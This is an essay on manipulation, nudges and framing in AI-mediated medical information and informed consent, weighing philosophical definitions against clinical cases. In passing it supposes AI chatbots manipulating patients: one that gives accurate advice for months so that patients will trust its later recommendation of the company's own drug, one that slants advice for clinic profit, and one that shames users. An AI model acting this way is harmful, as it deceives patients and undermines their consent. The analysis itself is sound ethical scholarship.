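# Nudging and Manipulation in AI-Mediated Information, and the Role of Human Clinicians

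## Persuasion, nudges, coercion and consent

Nudging and manipulation influence people's choices without argument or force. Ethicists have written about both for decades, usually with doctors, advertisers and governments in mind. AI systems now belong on that list because many people ask them medical questions. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026) reports that, in a June 2026 survey, 34% of US adults said they use chatbots for at least one health reason, and 15% said they use them to help decide whether to go to a doctor.

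These chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from text and generate language. An LLM's answer to a question about an operation includes only some of the facts, worded in a particular way. Both the selection and the wording can influence a patient's decision, even if every sentence is true. Some of this influence is harmless or helpful, and some looks like manipulation. How to distinguish the two, and whether it helps to have a doctor or nurse between the chatbot and the patient, depends on a few concepts that predate the technology.

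### Between argument and force

Rational persuasion means influencing someone by offering reasons and evidence that they can weigh. A surgeon does this when she shows a patient the scan, explains what the tumour will probably do, and leaves him to judge. Coercion means influencing someone by force, or by threats that leave them no acceptable alternative. Medical ethicists commonly place the two at opposite ends of a spectrum. *Paternalistic persuasion*, an article on how doctors try to persuade patients, attributes this spectrum to Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp, who ranked influences by how much they control the person, from persuasion at the low end to coercion at the high end. They called everything in between "manipulation".

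Beauchamp and his co-author James Childress put tactics as different as lying, framing information and using a particular tone of voice in the middle category. It is also hard to say where that category starts. *Blurred lines*, a study of home-based care, describes staff who sweet-talked and coaxed patients over time until they accepted what the staff preferred, and it places this close to persuasion. Yet *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists continual nagging among the tactics that one could reasonably call manipulation, and it isn't obvious what separates coaxing from nagging except who is describing it. The bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby wrote that the three-way division is "in desperate need of conceptual refining and ethical analysis", and *Two ethical concerns about the use of persuasive technology for vulnerable people* quotes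 her with approval.

Most philosophers use "manipulation" more narrowly, for influence that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion and that people commonly find objectionable. They disagree about what makes it objectionable. Proposed answers include hiding the influence, tricking the person and pressuring them.

### Nudges, and fast and slow thinking

Much of the recent argument over the middle ground between persuasion and coercion concerns nudges. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the term in their 2008 book *Nudge*. They define a nudge as any feature of how a choice is set up that predictably changes what people do without forbidding an option or significantly changing economic incentives. It must also be easy and cheap to avoid. For example, a cafeteria can nudge people towards fruit by placing it at eye level, but a ban on junk food is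 not a nudge because it forbids an option.

Four kinds matter for medical information:

- A default is what a person gets by doing nothing. More consumers end up with renewable electricity when the supplier provides it unless they opt out.
- A framing nudge words a fact in one way rather than another. A surgeon who wants a patient to accept an operation can give the survival rate and not the death rate.
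- A salience nudge draws attention to an option. Snack shops at Dutch railway stations sold more fruit after moving it next to the cash register.
- An informational nudge adds facts or makes them easier to understand, as nutrition labels on food do. Even a label steers, since it brings health to mind when the shopper may have been thinking about taste.

Psychologists distinguish two kinds of mental processing, and the distinction explains why nudges trouble people. Fast processing, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called System 1, is automatic and largely unconscious. It can make a number sound frightening before a person has thought about it. Slow processing, or System 2, is reflective and takes account of the person's goals. Defaults, framings and salience mainly affect fast processing, whereas a nutrition label supports slow processing by giving people information to consider.

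Some writers therefore reserve "nudge" for influences that work through fast thinking. Kiener's *When do nudges undermine voluntary consent?* (2021) applies the term to influences that are neither persuasion nor coercion and that trigger biases, rules of thumb or other mental shortcuts. A nutrition label presumably fits Thaler and Sunstein's definition but not Kiener's. Writers who seem to disagree about whether nudges manipulate people may just be defining the word differently.

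Researchers disagree about how well nudges work. Maier and colleagues corrected the published experiments for publication bias, the tendency to publish successes and leave out failures, and found no evidence of an overall effect. Government nudge units in Britain and the United States ran trials on more than 23 million people and found that some nudges worked, though much more weakly than the published literature had suggested. These averages combine very different techniques, and there is separate evidence on framing in medicine.

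### "90% survive" and "10% die"

A patient might be deciding whether to have an operation that 90 of every 100 people survive for at least a month. An AI tool drafting the sentence she will read or hear could write "90% survive" or "10% die". Both accurately describe the same result, but people choose differently depending on which one they hear. A framing effect is a change in people's choices that comes from wording the same fact differently. Kiener attributes this one to loss aversion, which makes people less likely to choose something when they hear about its harms than when they hear about its benefits.

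*On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (1982) asked 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. Some saw the results as chances of living and others as chances of dying. Surgery was substantially more attractive in the "living" version, to physicians as well as to patients and students. It was also more attractive when the treatments were named rather than left anonymous, and when the results were given as life expectancy rather than cumulative probabilities. An honest summary of a treatment can therefore influence the choice in several ways, of which framing the results as survival or death is the best known.

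*Puzzle*, a statistics teaching exercise, recounts a version of the framing experiment in which 84% of the doctors chose surgery after reading that survival in the first month was 90%, compared with 50% after reading that mortality was 10%. All the participants were imagining an illness. Someone who has cancer has more at stake and usually more time to decide, so the effect in a clinic could be smaller, or at least different.

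Some unintended influence is unavoidable, but that doesn't by itself justify deliberate influence. A defender of nudges can argue that no one should be blamed for how a prognosis is framed, because the patient must hear either the survival rate or the death rate, and if she hears both, one must come first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers this argument with the example of Jones, who is riding a crowded subway car to a job interview. He can't avoid bumping into other passengers, but that doesn't excuse him if he deliberately bumps a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes.

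The point seems right, but it doesn't settle how bad the intentional influence is, since Jones wants to harm his rival and a surgeon who says "90% survive" usually wants to help. AI adds a complication because the argument depends on intention. If a nudge has to be a deliberate change in how someone presents a choice, then a framing that no developer, hospital or doctor chose isn't strictly a nudge, even though it may influence the patient just as much.

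AI tools already write text for informed consent, at least in research settings. *Enhancing Patients' Informed Consent Through AI* (Dababneh, Hébert and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies, most of them on surgery or other procedures. Eighteen tested AI answers to patients' questions, ten tested AI-drafted consent documents, and five tested systems that helped to obtain consent. In the randomised trials, AI-assisted patients understood the risks of a procedure better than patients who went through consent with a physician. The models were mostly versions of ChatGPT from 2025 or earlier, so current ones probably do better.

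The studies' choice of measures matters more here than the old models' scores. All 18 question-answering studies assessed accuracy and nine assessed readability, but neither measure detects framing, since "90% survive" and "10% die" would score the same on both.

The wording of a user's question can also frame the advice. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) reports that language models gave different advice when the same probabilities were worded as gains or as losses. The wording mostly changed whether a model made a definite recommendation, and less often reversed the recommendation. With loss wording, the models rated the risk higher, and human raters found the replies more directive. The size of the effect differed between models. A frightened patient who types "10% die" may therefore get firmer or more alarming advice than a calm one who types "90% survive".

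### What consent requires

A patient's consent to a medical procedure is valid only if she is competent, informed and acting voluntarily. She must have the mental capacities that the decision requires, have the relevant information about the procedure, and be sufficiently free of control by others. If any of these conditions is not met, a surgeon who operates wrongs her, and Kiener notes that the operation may amount to battery, assault or negligence.

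Consent can fail to be voluntary in ways that more information wouldn't fix. Faden, Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a physician who makes it clear that he or she will be upset if the patient doesn't take a drug. The patient isn't convinced that the drug is the best course, but feels intimidated and agrees for the sake of the relationship. This patient may know everything about the drug, but it is doubtful whether the decision was the patient's own. Faden and her co-authors call the case manipulation rather than coercion because refusing would have been awkward and difficult, but not overwhelmingly so.

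Framing is a harder case, since nobody has pressured the patient who reads "90% survive". She is competent and knows the survival rate. One could argue that she is still badly informed, because she never really took in that 10% die. Kiener assumes that the patient has enough information and asks whether an influence like this can make consent involuntary by itself.

Whether a patient's consent is valid is a separate question from whether the doctor behaved well. A doctor might word a risk in a way that colleagues would criticise and still obtain valid consent. Ethicists have proposed conditions for acceptable nudging, including that the patient could notice the nudge and easily resist it, but failing to meet such a condition doesn't necessarily make the consent invalid.

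### Three routes to the patient

The same sentence can reach the patient in different ways, and the difference affects who has a chance to change it.

When information goes directly from AI to patient, the patient reads the chatbot's answer alone. If she reads "10% die" and decides against the operation, she may never mention the figure to a doctor who could have put it in context. People who use chatbots to decide whether to seek care at all are in this position.

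The alternative is human mediation, in which the AI tool drafts a summary or consent form and a clinician reads it and decides what reaches the patient and how. The clinician can add the missing figure, rewrite the sentence, or pass the draft on unchanged. She can also be swayed by the framing herself, as the physicians were in 1982. Clinicians already frame information for one another. *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care* gives the example of a patient handover, where the way one team presents the case shapes how the receiving team judges it. A clinician reading an AI draft is in much the same position as the receiving team.

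In the remaining route, the patient gets information from AI before meeting the clinician. Patients often seek it out themselves. West Health (2026), reporting a survey with Gallup of more than 5,500 US adults, found that one in four had used AI for health information or advice, and that over half of recent users research questions before or after seeing a doctor. Clinics can also arrange it. The ASCO Post's *AI Avatar Doctor Leads to Improved Patient Understanding of Radiation Treatment Plans* describes an AI avatar that talked with cancer patients about their radiotherapy options before the in-person consultation. Those patients reported feeling more knowledgeable and less stressed than patients who hadn't used it. On this route, the clinician doesn't decide what the patient reads beforehand, and can correct the first framing only after it has influenced the patient.

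An experiment that did not involve AI suggests why the order could matter. Ahmad, Jensen and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Patient Portal Message Framing on Treatment Preferences and Expectations*, asked 195 US adults to imagine being 60 with a painful knee. Everyone saw the same scan result, a torn meniscus (a pad of cartilage in the knee), followed by a short message from a specialist in one of three wordings. After the neutral message, 54% preferred an injection or surgery. After the message that mentioned "damage", 74% did, and more people expected little from physical therapy. Current guidelines for such tears in older patients mainly favour treatment without surgery.

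The size of that effect is uncertain. The confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 1.17 to 5.06, so the shift could be anything from slight to very large. The respondents were paid online workers with an average age of 34. They may not have answered carefully, since 96% had at least a bachelor's degree, yet 93% said they at least sometimes needed help reading medical material. Still, the effect is in the same direction as the 1982 result, and the respondents formed their preference before anyone had counselled them.

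### Two questions about manipulation

Suppose the AI tool writes "90% survive" and the patient agrees to the operation. Was she manipulated, and if so, did anyone do something wrong? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats these as separate questions that a theory of manipulation must answer. The identification question is which influences are manipulative and how to recognise them, and the evaluation question is what, if anything, is wrong with manipulative influences, and when. Someone could believe that the sentence manipulated the patient but was justified because the operation saved her life, or that it wasn't manipulation but the tool should still have also said that 10% die.

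How broadly manipulation is defined limits how harshly it can be judged. If manipulation includes everything between rational persuasion and coercion, as Faden and Beauchamp define it, and is always wrong whatever the consequences, then only rational persuasion is ever legitimate, and a doctor who uses a reassuring tone of voice has done wrong. Few people would accept that. Anyone who keeps the broad definition therefore has to judge manipulation less harshly, so that calling "90% survive" manipulative only places it between rational persuasion and coercion. A narrower definition can support a harsher judgment, but it has to specify which of the influences in between count as manipulation and what distinguishes them from the rest.

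## Manipulation as influence that bypasses reasoning or hides itself

The most familiar way to narrow the definition is to say that manipulation bypasses reason, producing a choice through something other than the person's own weighing of reasons. This is appealing because it makes manipulation the natural opposite of rational persuasion.

"Bypassing reasoning" can be read narrowly or broadly. If it means that the person does not think at all, hardly anything is manipulation. If it means only that something other than a reason affected the choice, then a candidate who wears a good suit to a job interview is manipulating the interviewer. Philosophers have tried several meanings between these extremes, testing each against cases that most people would confidently say are or are not manipulation.

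### Influence that skips deliberation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical subliminal message, "Drink Coke", that changes what people do without their thinking about it. Real subliminal advertising almost certainly doesn't work like this, but if it did, it would clearly be manipulation. *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014) recounts a more elaborate case from the philosopher Alfred Mele. A dean wants an academic named Beth to work harder and hires psychologists to brainwash her. They remove the values that were holding her back and install those of a highly productive scholar, without giving her a chance to consider whether she wants to change.

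The philosopher Eric Cave also counts influence on unconscious motives as manipulation, and calls it "motive manipulation". He distinguishes these motives from a person's concerns, which are the things she consciously favours. In an example that Gorin borrows from Cave, someone who has grudgingly agreed to go to the theatre triggers a companion's buried compulsion to check the stove. The companion turns back towards home and they miss the play.

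Cave doesn't claim that all manipulation works this way, and that claim would be hard to defend. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes Irving, who has failed to persuade Tonya with reasons, and lists ten tactics he might try next, including charming her, making her feel guilty and threatening to withdraw his friendship. People ordinarily call such tactics manipulation, yet none of them stops Tonya from deliberating. A guilt trip even requires some thought, since she has to understand what Irving accuses her of and see that giving in would relieve the guilt.

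The strict reading doesn't help anyone judge medical cases either, because only brainwashing, compulsions and imaginary advertisements satisfy it. The patient who takes a drug to avoid upsetting her doctor has thought about it. A patient who reads "90% survive" has to understand the number and compare the operation with her other options before the wording can affect her decision.

### Influence that escapes notice

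On a looser reading, influence can be manipulative without switching off a person's deliberation, as long as the person doesn't notice it. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defined manipulation in 2019 as covert influence, meaning influence that a person isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. The political theorist Alan Ware had already suggested in 1981 that the target of manipulation doesn't know or understand how someone is influencing her.

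This reading fits framing well. A patient can see the words "90% survive", but she probably doesn't realise that "10% die" would have left her less willing to have the operation. The reading also covers lies, misdirection and gaslighting, which means making someone doubt her own judgment. It explains why manipulation seems to threaten autonomy. If autonomy involves reflecting critically on one's motives, a person can't reflect in this way on an influence she never notices.

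But it matters what has to be hidden. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, mentions the outcome the influencer wants, the psychological mechanism, and how the influence came about. Suppose a hospital gives a patient a consent form drafted by an LLM. She can guess that the hospital expects her to agree, so the outcome isn't hidden. If the mechanism is what counts, the form would manipulate a patient who hasn't heard of framing effects but not one who has. Klenk points out that if the origin of the text is what counts, any unlabelled AI output is manipulative, which would include a list of visiting hours.

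The main objection to defining manipulation as hidden influence is that a lot of it happens in plain sight. Nagging and peer pressure are hard to miss, and so are many guilt trips, whose targets may know what is happening but still feel guilty and give in. Jongepier and Klenk (2022) add in *Online manipulation* that people complain about manipulative advertising while they are looking at it, for example when advertisements for camping gear follow them around after they watch one outdoor documentary. If manipulation were hidden by definition, these people would be misusing the word.

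Jongepier and Klenk also set out how a defender could respond:

- Open pressure might really be coercion. This seems wrong for most nagging, since a parent whose teenager nags for a new phone can go on saying no.
- The influencer might only need to intend the influence to be hidden, whether or not the attempt succeeds. This deals with clumsy advertisers, but not with a friend who lays on the guilt and doesn't care who notices.
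- A person might know in the abstract that a website is manipulating her and lose sight of it while she is absorbed in using it. This may well be true of social media. It is less convincing for a nagged parent, who is thinking about little else.

### Influence with a hidden purpose

Another response is that the influence can be obvious as long as the intention behind it is hidden. Radim Belohrad argues that manipulators always project intentions that differ from their real ones. Gregory Whitfield, writing about politics, defines manipulation partly by its use of methods that obscure the manipulator's intentions and make them deniable. On this view, people let their guard down when they misread someone's purpose. Shakespeare's Othello knows that Iago is advising him, but he thinks the advice is friendly when Iago means to destroy him.

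A version of this problem arises whenever a patient assumes that advice is disinterested. If a clinic's chatbot presented an operation favourably because the clinic earned more from it, the patient would know the chatbot was advising her but would misjudge how far to trust it. The hidden-intention view explains what is wrong here better than the hidden-influence view does.

It still fails when the manipulator's purpose is open. Everyone in the house knows the teenager wants the phone, and adolescents who press a friend to smoke don't hide what they want. Whitfield requires only that the manipulator could plausibly deny the intention, which is a weaker condition than outright concealment, but the Stanford Encyclopedia doubts that this is enough. Nagging works whether or not the nagger could deny wanting anything.

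AI raises a different difficulty for this view, because there may be no intention to hide anything. Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, argues that standard accounts of manipulation presuppose a manipulative intention or attitude. Graff argues that nobody can identify one in many cases of algorithmic curation, where software selects the posts and advertisements people see, and concludes that manipulation is the wrong concept for much of this influence. A framing that nobody chose isn't strictly a nudge, and by Graff's reasoning it wouldn't be manipulation either.

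### Influence that isn't rational

On the loosest reading, someone manipulates people by bringing non-rational influences into their deliberation, whether or not they notice. The philosopher Joseph Raz wrote that manipulation, unlike coercion, leaves a person's options alone and instead "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". Guilt trips, nagging and framing all qualify. This is a clear improvement on the stricter readings, which require that something escape the person's attention.

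Many influences that hardly anyone would call manipulation also bypass reasoning. Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby gives the example of a graphic warning about smoking. A smoker who already knows the risks learns nothing from a picture of a diseased lung, so if the picture moves him, something other than new information is responsible. Parents also work on a child's feelings when they ask how she would feel if someone took her toys. Job candidates dress up for interviews because they expect it to help, even though one day's choice of clothes tells an interviewer very little about how they will behave.

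Even if these are all manipulation and some manipulation is harmless, we would still need to know what separates the harmless kind from the rest. Raz's word "perverts" suggests that he had in mind something worse than just any non-rational influence, but it doesn't make clear what.

Another way out is to count some emotions as rational. Jongepier and Klenk note that philosophers have long regarded anger at an injustice as a rational response to it. A patient who feels afraid on hearing that an operation kills one patient in ten has likewise understood something about the operation. A doctor who lets her feel that fear isn't bypassing her reason, but one who works her into a panic over a trivial risk may be. I think most people would accept this distinction, but to draw it we must first judge how much fear the risk warrants, and we were supposed to get that judgment from the idea of bypassing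 reason.

### Manipulating people through their reasoning

The smoking warnings are non-rational influence without manipulation. Gorin also challenges the criterion, using a case of manipulation that works through the victim's reasoning. A presidential candidate who needs the votes of religious conservatives regularly quotes Scripture while arguing for his policies, although he is very sceptical that God exists or that Scripture is true. The voters infer that he is like them, and some vote for him for that reason.

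He has plausibly manipulated these voters, but he hasn't bypassed their reasoning, because his plan depends on it. A voter who couldn't work out what the quotations implied about the candidate would have no more reason to support him than before.

A natural reply is that the candidate subverted the voters' reasoning without bypassing it. Gorin asks what subverting could mean. It might mean putting people in a state of mind in which they can't reason properly, as when officials use a compliant media to frighten the public before proposing a security law. But this definition doesn't cover a medical case he describes.

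Ms Jackson is 90, and her doctor, Dr Rasmussin, expects her to live no more than six months. She insists on treatment for a curable ailment that doesn't threaten her life. The treatment is expensive and uses scarce resources, so Dr Rasmussin has already decided not to provide it, but he doesn't want to hurt her by calling it futile. Instead of telling her that 90% of patients survive the treatment, he tells her that 10% don't, which is equally true. She decides that it is too risky and "refuses" it.

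Dr Rasmussin has used a bias that Ms Jackson already had, rather than putting her into a panic or triggering a compulsion. Gorin therefore considers a broader meaning, on which a person's reasoning is subverted when something stops it from serving its function of getting her what she wants. Ms Jackson wants every chance of better health and a longer life, and the wording led her to turn down one of those chances.

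Even this doesn't cover every case. In another of Gorin's examples, someone plans to tell you an enormous lie in two months' time. Until then, he gives you sensible advice and sound arguments to win your trust. But he has to leave the country and never tells the lie. Your reasoning has worked properly throughout, and you are better informed than before. If you later learned of his plan, though, you would probably conclude that he had been manipulating you all along.

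The case is uncomfortable for anyone who judges an influence by its content alone, even if, as some readers may think, he was only preparing to manipulate you and the advice itself was just advice. A company could run a chatbot that gave accurate health advice for months so that patients would believe it when it recommended the company's own drug. Someone who checked the early answers for errors would find none.

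### Influence that fails to track reasons

Several philosophers have responded by dropping the claim that manipulation bypasses reasoning while keeping the idea that it is hostile to reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports three such accounts. Jason Hanna suggests that manipulation, or at least some types of it, intentionally uses non-rational means that make the target's deliberation worse. Gorin, in later work, describes it as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. Roughly, the manipulator doesn't let the reasons that bear on a choice determine how he influences that choice. Massimo Renzo argued in 2025 that manipulators intentionally exploit people's capacity to act on reasons to undermine their efforts to respond to those reasons well. The victim may do something she has no good reason to do, or do the right thing for the wrong reason.

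All three accounts can excuse the smoking warning, which helps a smoker give a known danger the weight it deserves. They differ on harder cases. Suppose a surgeon says "90% survive" because he knows it will make his patient agree, and the operation is best for her by her own standards. If "10% die" would have frightened her out of a sensible decision, the surgeon may have improved her deliberation, and on Hanna's account he hasn't clearly manipulated her. On Renzo's account he may have, because she did what she had reason to do, but partly because of the wording. On Gorin's account, the answer depends largely on whether he chose the sentence for what it told her or only for its effect.

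Gorin discusses a similar case, in which a doctor uses framing to help a severely depressed patient make the decision that fits her own considered judgments. He thinks the doctor manipulates her, though not wrongly. Someone who starts from Hanna's definition could just as reasonably deny that this is manipulation. The disagreement is partly about whether to judge an influence by its result or by its method.

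### Which reasons?

Applying these accounts requires knowing which reasons an influence should track. The Stanford Encyclopedia identifies this as the main challenge for such accounts, because philosophers distinguish many kinds of reasons, including subjective and objective, and prudential and moral.

In Ms Jackson's case, Hanna's account could give opposite verdicts on Dr Rasmussin's framing, depending on which reasons set the standard for good deliberation. By her own standards, Ms Jackson had good reason to insist on the treatment, and the framing led her away from it. But Dr Rasmussin believed that a younger or healthier patient would benefit more. If he was right, and if moral reasons count, the framing may have led her towards what she had most reason to do. Renzo's account is more consistent here, because even if refusing was right, Ms Jackson refused out of fear of the risk rather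 than concern for another patient.

Judging influence only by the person's own beliefs and values misses some manipulation, though it may seem respectful. Gorin imagines a man who believes that life without God would be meaningless and not worth living. His cousin, who stands to inherit his money, presents him with the most powerful arguments against God's existence. The man thinks them over, accepts them and ends his life. He reasoned consistently from what he believed, so the cousin did nothing wrong by a standard based on the man's existing beliefs. Explaining what the cousin did wrong seems to require saying that the man had reasons to live that he didn't recognise.

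Anyone who built a medical chatbot would face a similar choice. If the chatbot took patients' beliefs as given, it could exploit a patient's mistaken belief that surgery makes cancer spread. If it went by the reasons patients really have, its developers would need a view on how to weigh an extra year of life against a year of side effects. Patients disagree about this, and can do so rationally.

Dowding and Oprea (2024), in *Manipulation in Politics and Public Policy*, complain that many philosophical accounts fail to consider how far actual people fall short of the rational ideal. A frightened patient who has just received a diagnosis may not weigh the evidence perfectly whatever the doctor says, so comparing her with a perfect reasoner reveals little about what the doctor did. A fairer comparison is with how she would have reasoned if the doctor had been trying to help her understand, though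 this too requires some guesswork.

### Using the criterion to design AI

Klenk asks which definition of manipulation would help developers build AI systems that don't manipulate people. Developers who think of manipulation as hidden influence will look for things that users can't see and may add disclaimers, while those who think of it as social pressure will look at messages that users can see. One of his examples is a health assistant that looks through a user's recent purchases and writes, "You should be ashamed of yourself for ordering that meal". This message is overt, and a disclaimer wouldn't make it less unpleasant.

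Klenk argues that the hidden-influence criterion is both too broad and too narrow. It is too broad because many of our decisions come from mental processes that we don't notice, and these often seem legitimate. This objection is weaker than it looks, since a process in someone's own head isn't by itself an influence from another person. A better example might be a nurse whose calm voice reassures a patient without either of them noticing. The criterion is too narrow because it misses open manipulation. An estate agent may bake cookies to make a house smell homely for buyers who know what the agent is doing. A website may make a subscription so tiresome to cancel that customers give up, even though they can see why it is tiresome.

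He also has a moral objection. If manipulation has to be hidden, then exposing it ends it, and this invites policymakers to train potential victims to spot manipulation when they should be regulating the people responsible. The worry is reasonable, particularly for patients, who are often ill and tired when they need advice. But a regulator could accept the definition and still require developers, rather than patients, to expose manipulation.

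Klenk thinks the bypassing criterion has the same two faults. He takes "bypassing rationality" to mean bypassing conscious deliberation, and objects that this would count testimony as manipulation, since people often believe a credible source without consciously working through the evidence. This objection is especially strong in medicine, where a patient who trusts her oncologist about a drug's side effects is usually being sensible. The criterion would also include mental shortcuts that serve people well, such as choosing the option they recognise when recognition is a good guide. But it would miss peer pressure and charm, which don't seem to bypass deliberation.

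Whether a guilt trip bypasses rationality depends on how strictly the criterion is read. Klenk gives an AI-written guilt trip for a charity as a clear example of bypassing rationality, because it targets the donor's emotions. On the strict reading, guilt trips are a standard example of manipulation that doesn't bypass rationality. Two developers could agree to build a system that never bypasses users' reason and still disagree about whether it may send this message.

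Wording alone can't settle whether a statement is manipulative. Klenk points out that "you promised to give it to me!" may be part of a guilt trip or of an innocent conversation, so software that scans text for manipulation would also need information about context and purpose. He proposes looking at whether the influencer chose a method of influence in order to give people reasons.

### What the criterion still detects

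None of these versions works as a complete definition, but they agree on some cases. Alan Strudler wrote in 2005 that changing someone's behaviour by a chain of events that works "only because the person is unaware of that chain" is sufficient for manipulation, though not the only form it takes. This criterion covers the subliminal message, the theatregoer's trick with the stove and Dr Rasmussin's choice of words. It doesn't cover the suit and the smoking warning, which still have an effect even though interviewers know that candidates dress up and smokers know what the pictures are for. *Defining Manipulation* (2025) describes manipulation as influence that doesn't respect a person's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice, and claims only that this captures many cases, including many that involve trickery or covert influence.

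The effect of framing is unusually easy to check because both wordings report the same fact. Dr Rasmussin could tell Ms Jackson that 90% of patients survive and ask whether she still wants to refuse. If she changed her mind, it would be hard to argue that the risk itself had led her to refuse. The same check would work on a sentence drafted by an AI tool. It could show that the wording had influenced the patient, but not whether anyone had chosen the wording for that purpose.

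## Manipulation as trickery, pressure or disregard for reasons

Dr Rasmussin told Ms Jackson that 10% of patients don't survive because he expected it to put her off. Several philosophers locate manipulation in choices like his, rather than in whether the influence bypassed the target's reasoning. Some look for trickery and others for pressure. The philosopher Michael Klenk looks for indifference to whether the influence helps the other person see her reasons.

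### Trickery

In 1996 Robert Noggle proposed that manipulation is similar to deception but broader. In his account, a liar tries to give someone a false belief, while a manipulator tries to give someone a belief, desire or emotion that falls short of the norms for that kind of mental state. Beliefs should be true, and a person making a decision should attend to the facts that matter most for it. Her desires should match what she thinks she has most reason to do, and her emotions should suit the situation.

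This resolves a problem for the idea of bypassing reason, which is that much non-rational influence is innocent. In *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, Barnhill quotes Noggle's example of someone who describes starving children in Rwanda so vividly that the listener feels sad enough to take their suffering seriously. The speaker influences the listener's emotions in order to improve them, which Noggle calls "non-rational counselling". A graphic smoking warning is innocent for the same reason.

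Barnhill separates good and bad guilt in the same way. Janice has booked a holiday in Brazil, and her father Mike keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear, although his real objection is the cost. She feels guilty and cancels. In a second case, Janice has embezzled money from her employer, and Mike keeps telling her that it was wrong until she gives it back. He makes her feel guilty both times, but only the guilt about the holiday exceeds what he thinks she should feel. Similarly, the smell of fresh cookies is a poor reason to buy a house but a good reason to buy cookies, so a bakery that puts a warm batch in the window isn't manipulating anyone.

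Noggle judges influence by the influencer's own standards. Suppose a surgeon wrongly believes a small risk is terrifying, and frightens a patient about it. On Noggle's account he hasn't manipulated her, just as someone who repeats a falsehood he believes hasn't lied. Jason Hanna prefers an objective standard, under which the surgeon could be a manipulator. Dr Rasmussin's case is easier if he thought Ms Jackson's fear was out of proportion to the risk.

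Claudia Mills has a narrower version, in which the manipulator knowingly offers bad reasons disguised as good ones. A clinic would fit her description if it recommended an operation as "our most popular" while knowing that popularity had no bearing on whether it suited the patient. Barnhill objects that Mills's version leaves out the house seller who bakes cookies, because the seller gives the buyers no reason at all.

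Barnhill thinks Noggle's definition is nearly right but too broad. In one of her fictional cases, the political adviser Karl Rove tells President George W. Bush that decisions that look tough, such as invading Iraq, will get him re-elected. In the story, Rove knows this is a bad motive for starting a war. He is therefore making Bush fall short of an ideal, but he is only giving advice. Barnhill explains this by arguing that appeals to self-interest usually serve the person's interests. She adds the condition that the target must fall short in a way that typically isn't in the target's self-interest, or probably isn't in the circumstances.

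The word "typically" in Barnhill's definition matters for medicine. She describes a patient who stubbornly refuses his heart medicine until a nurse asks flirtatiously, "You're not going to make me beg, are you?" He smiles and takes it. The medicine greatly reduces his risk of another heart attack, so the nurse's request would not be manipulation if manipulation had to work against the target's interests. Barnhill counts it as manipulation anyway, presumably because letting a flirtation settle a medical decision is a bad habit even when it turns out well. She also excludes lying and intimidation from her definition one by one, and concedes that readers may find this ad hoc.

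Trickery accounts don't explain open pressure well. Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes Mark, a horrible cook, who tells his wife Carola that he will hurt himself if she doesn't eat his food. He isn't trying to give her a false belief, and if he means what he says, her alarm is appropriate. Most people would still call this manipulation or, more specifically, emotional blackmail.

### Pressure

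One could instead start from cases like Carola's and say that manipulation is pressure too weak to be coercion. The standard medical example is Faden, Beauchamp and King's physician, who will be upset if the patient doesn't take a drug. They place this physician between one who convinces the patient with reasons and one who forces the drug on him. This first physician hides nothing, and the patient gives in to the physician's role and authority.

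Michael Kligman and Charles Culver tried to distinguish persuasion from this kind of pressure. On their view, persuasion gives way to pressure when the influencer stops trying in good faith to convince the other person that the action fits her own assessment, and instead seeks her agreement by pressing on whatever motives he thinks he can exploit. Pressure becomes coercion when the incentives are so strong that it would be unreasonable to expect any rational person to resist them. A chatbot that asked a patient four times whether she was sure about declining an operation would be applying mild pressure in this sense.

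Pressure accounts have the opposite gap from trickery accounts, because they leave out manipulation that involves no pressure. Nobody pressures the patient who reads "90% survive", and Iago doesn't pressure Othello. Most philosophers who write about pressure accept this and claim only that some manipulation consists of pressure.

Some non-coercive pressure may not be manipulation either. Barnhill imagines that you and a stranger grab the same coat at a clearance sale, and he says angrily, "Let it go, or you'll be sorry!" You don't believe he would hurt you, but you let go. Barnhill calls this intimidation, not manipulation, because he overpowers your will without changing it. The case of the physician with the drug seems no different, since Faden and her co-authors describe that patient as intimidated too.

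### Joining the two

Joel Rudinow's 1978 definition includes both trickery and pressure, since someone can try to manipulate another person either by deceiving her or by playing on a supposed weakness of hers. In an example that Barnhill retells, Jones is getting ready for his weekly poker game when his wife appears in a see-through nightie and starts nibbling his ear. He accuses her of trying to manipulate him into staying at home, and she admits it at once. She is counting on a weakness without deceiving him.

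Rudinow's definition covers far more cases than trickery or pressure alone, but it doesn't explain why people use one word for a swindle and a seduction. Patricia Greenspan suggested that manipulation is partly deception and partly coercion. That is often true, as when someone applying peer pressure also exaggerates how much the peers will disapprove. But people can also apply peer pressure without exaggerating, or misdirect someone without pressuring them.

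The missing explanation also matters in practice. In his work on generative AI, Klenk points out that developers who used a definition that lists alternatives would have to specify each time which kind of manipulation they were designing against.

In *Manipulation* (2025), Noggle argues that all ordinary manipulation, whether by trickery or pressure, works by getting people to make mistakes. A trick leads someone into a faulty belief, desire or emotion, as he said in 1996. Pressure leads someone into weakness of will, or akrasia, which means doing one thing while judging that another would be better. A parent makes this mistake if she buys her teenager a new phone while still thinking that the teenager shouldn't have one.

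The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether the claim about weakness of will can convince people, and cites criticism by the philosopher Shlomo Cohen. The example of the physician with the drug shows a problem with the claim. The patient takes the drug without being convinced that it is the best course, which looks like weakness of will. But if he has thought it over and decided that a second-best drug is worth accepting to stay on good terms with his doctor, he has done what he judged best and hasn't made a mistake, even though the doctor has pressed him just as hard.

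Noggle could say that this doctor didn't manipulate the patient, but he would then have to give up a standard example of manipulative pressure. He could also say that the patient overestimated how bad the doctor's displeasure would be for him. The fault would then lie in a belief, and the example would be one of trickery.

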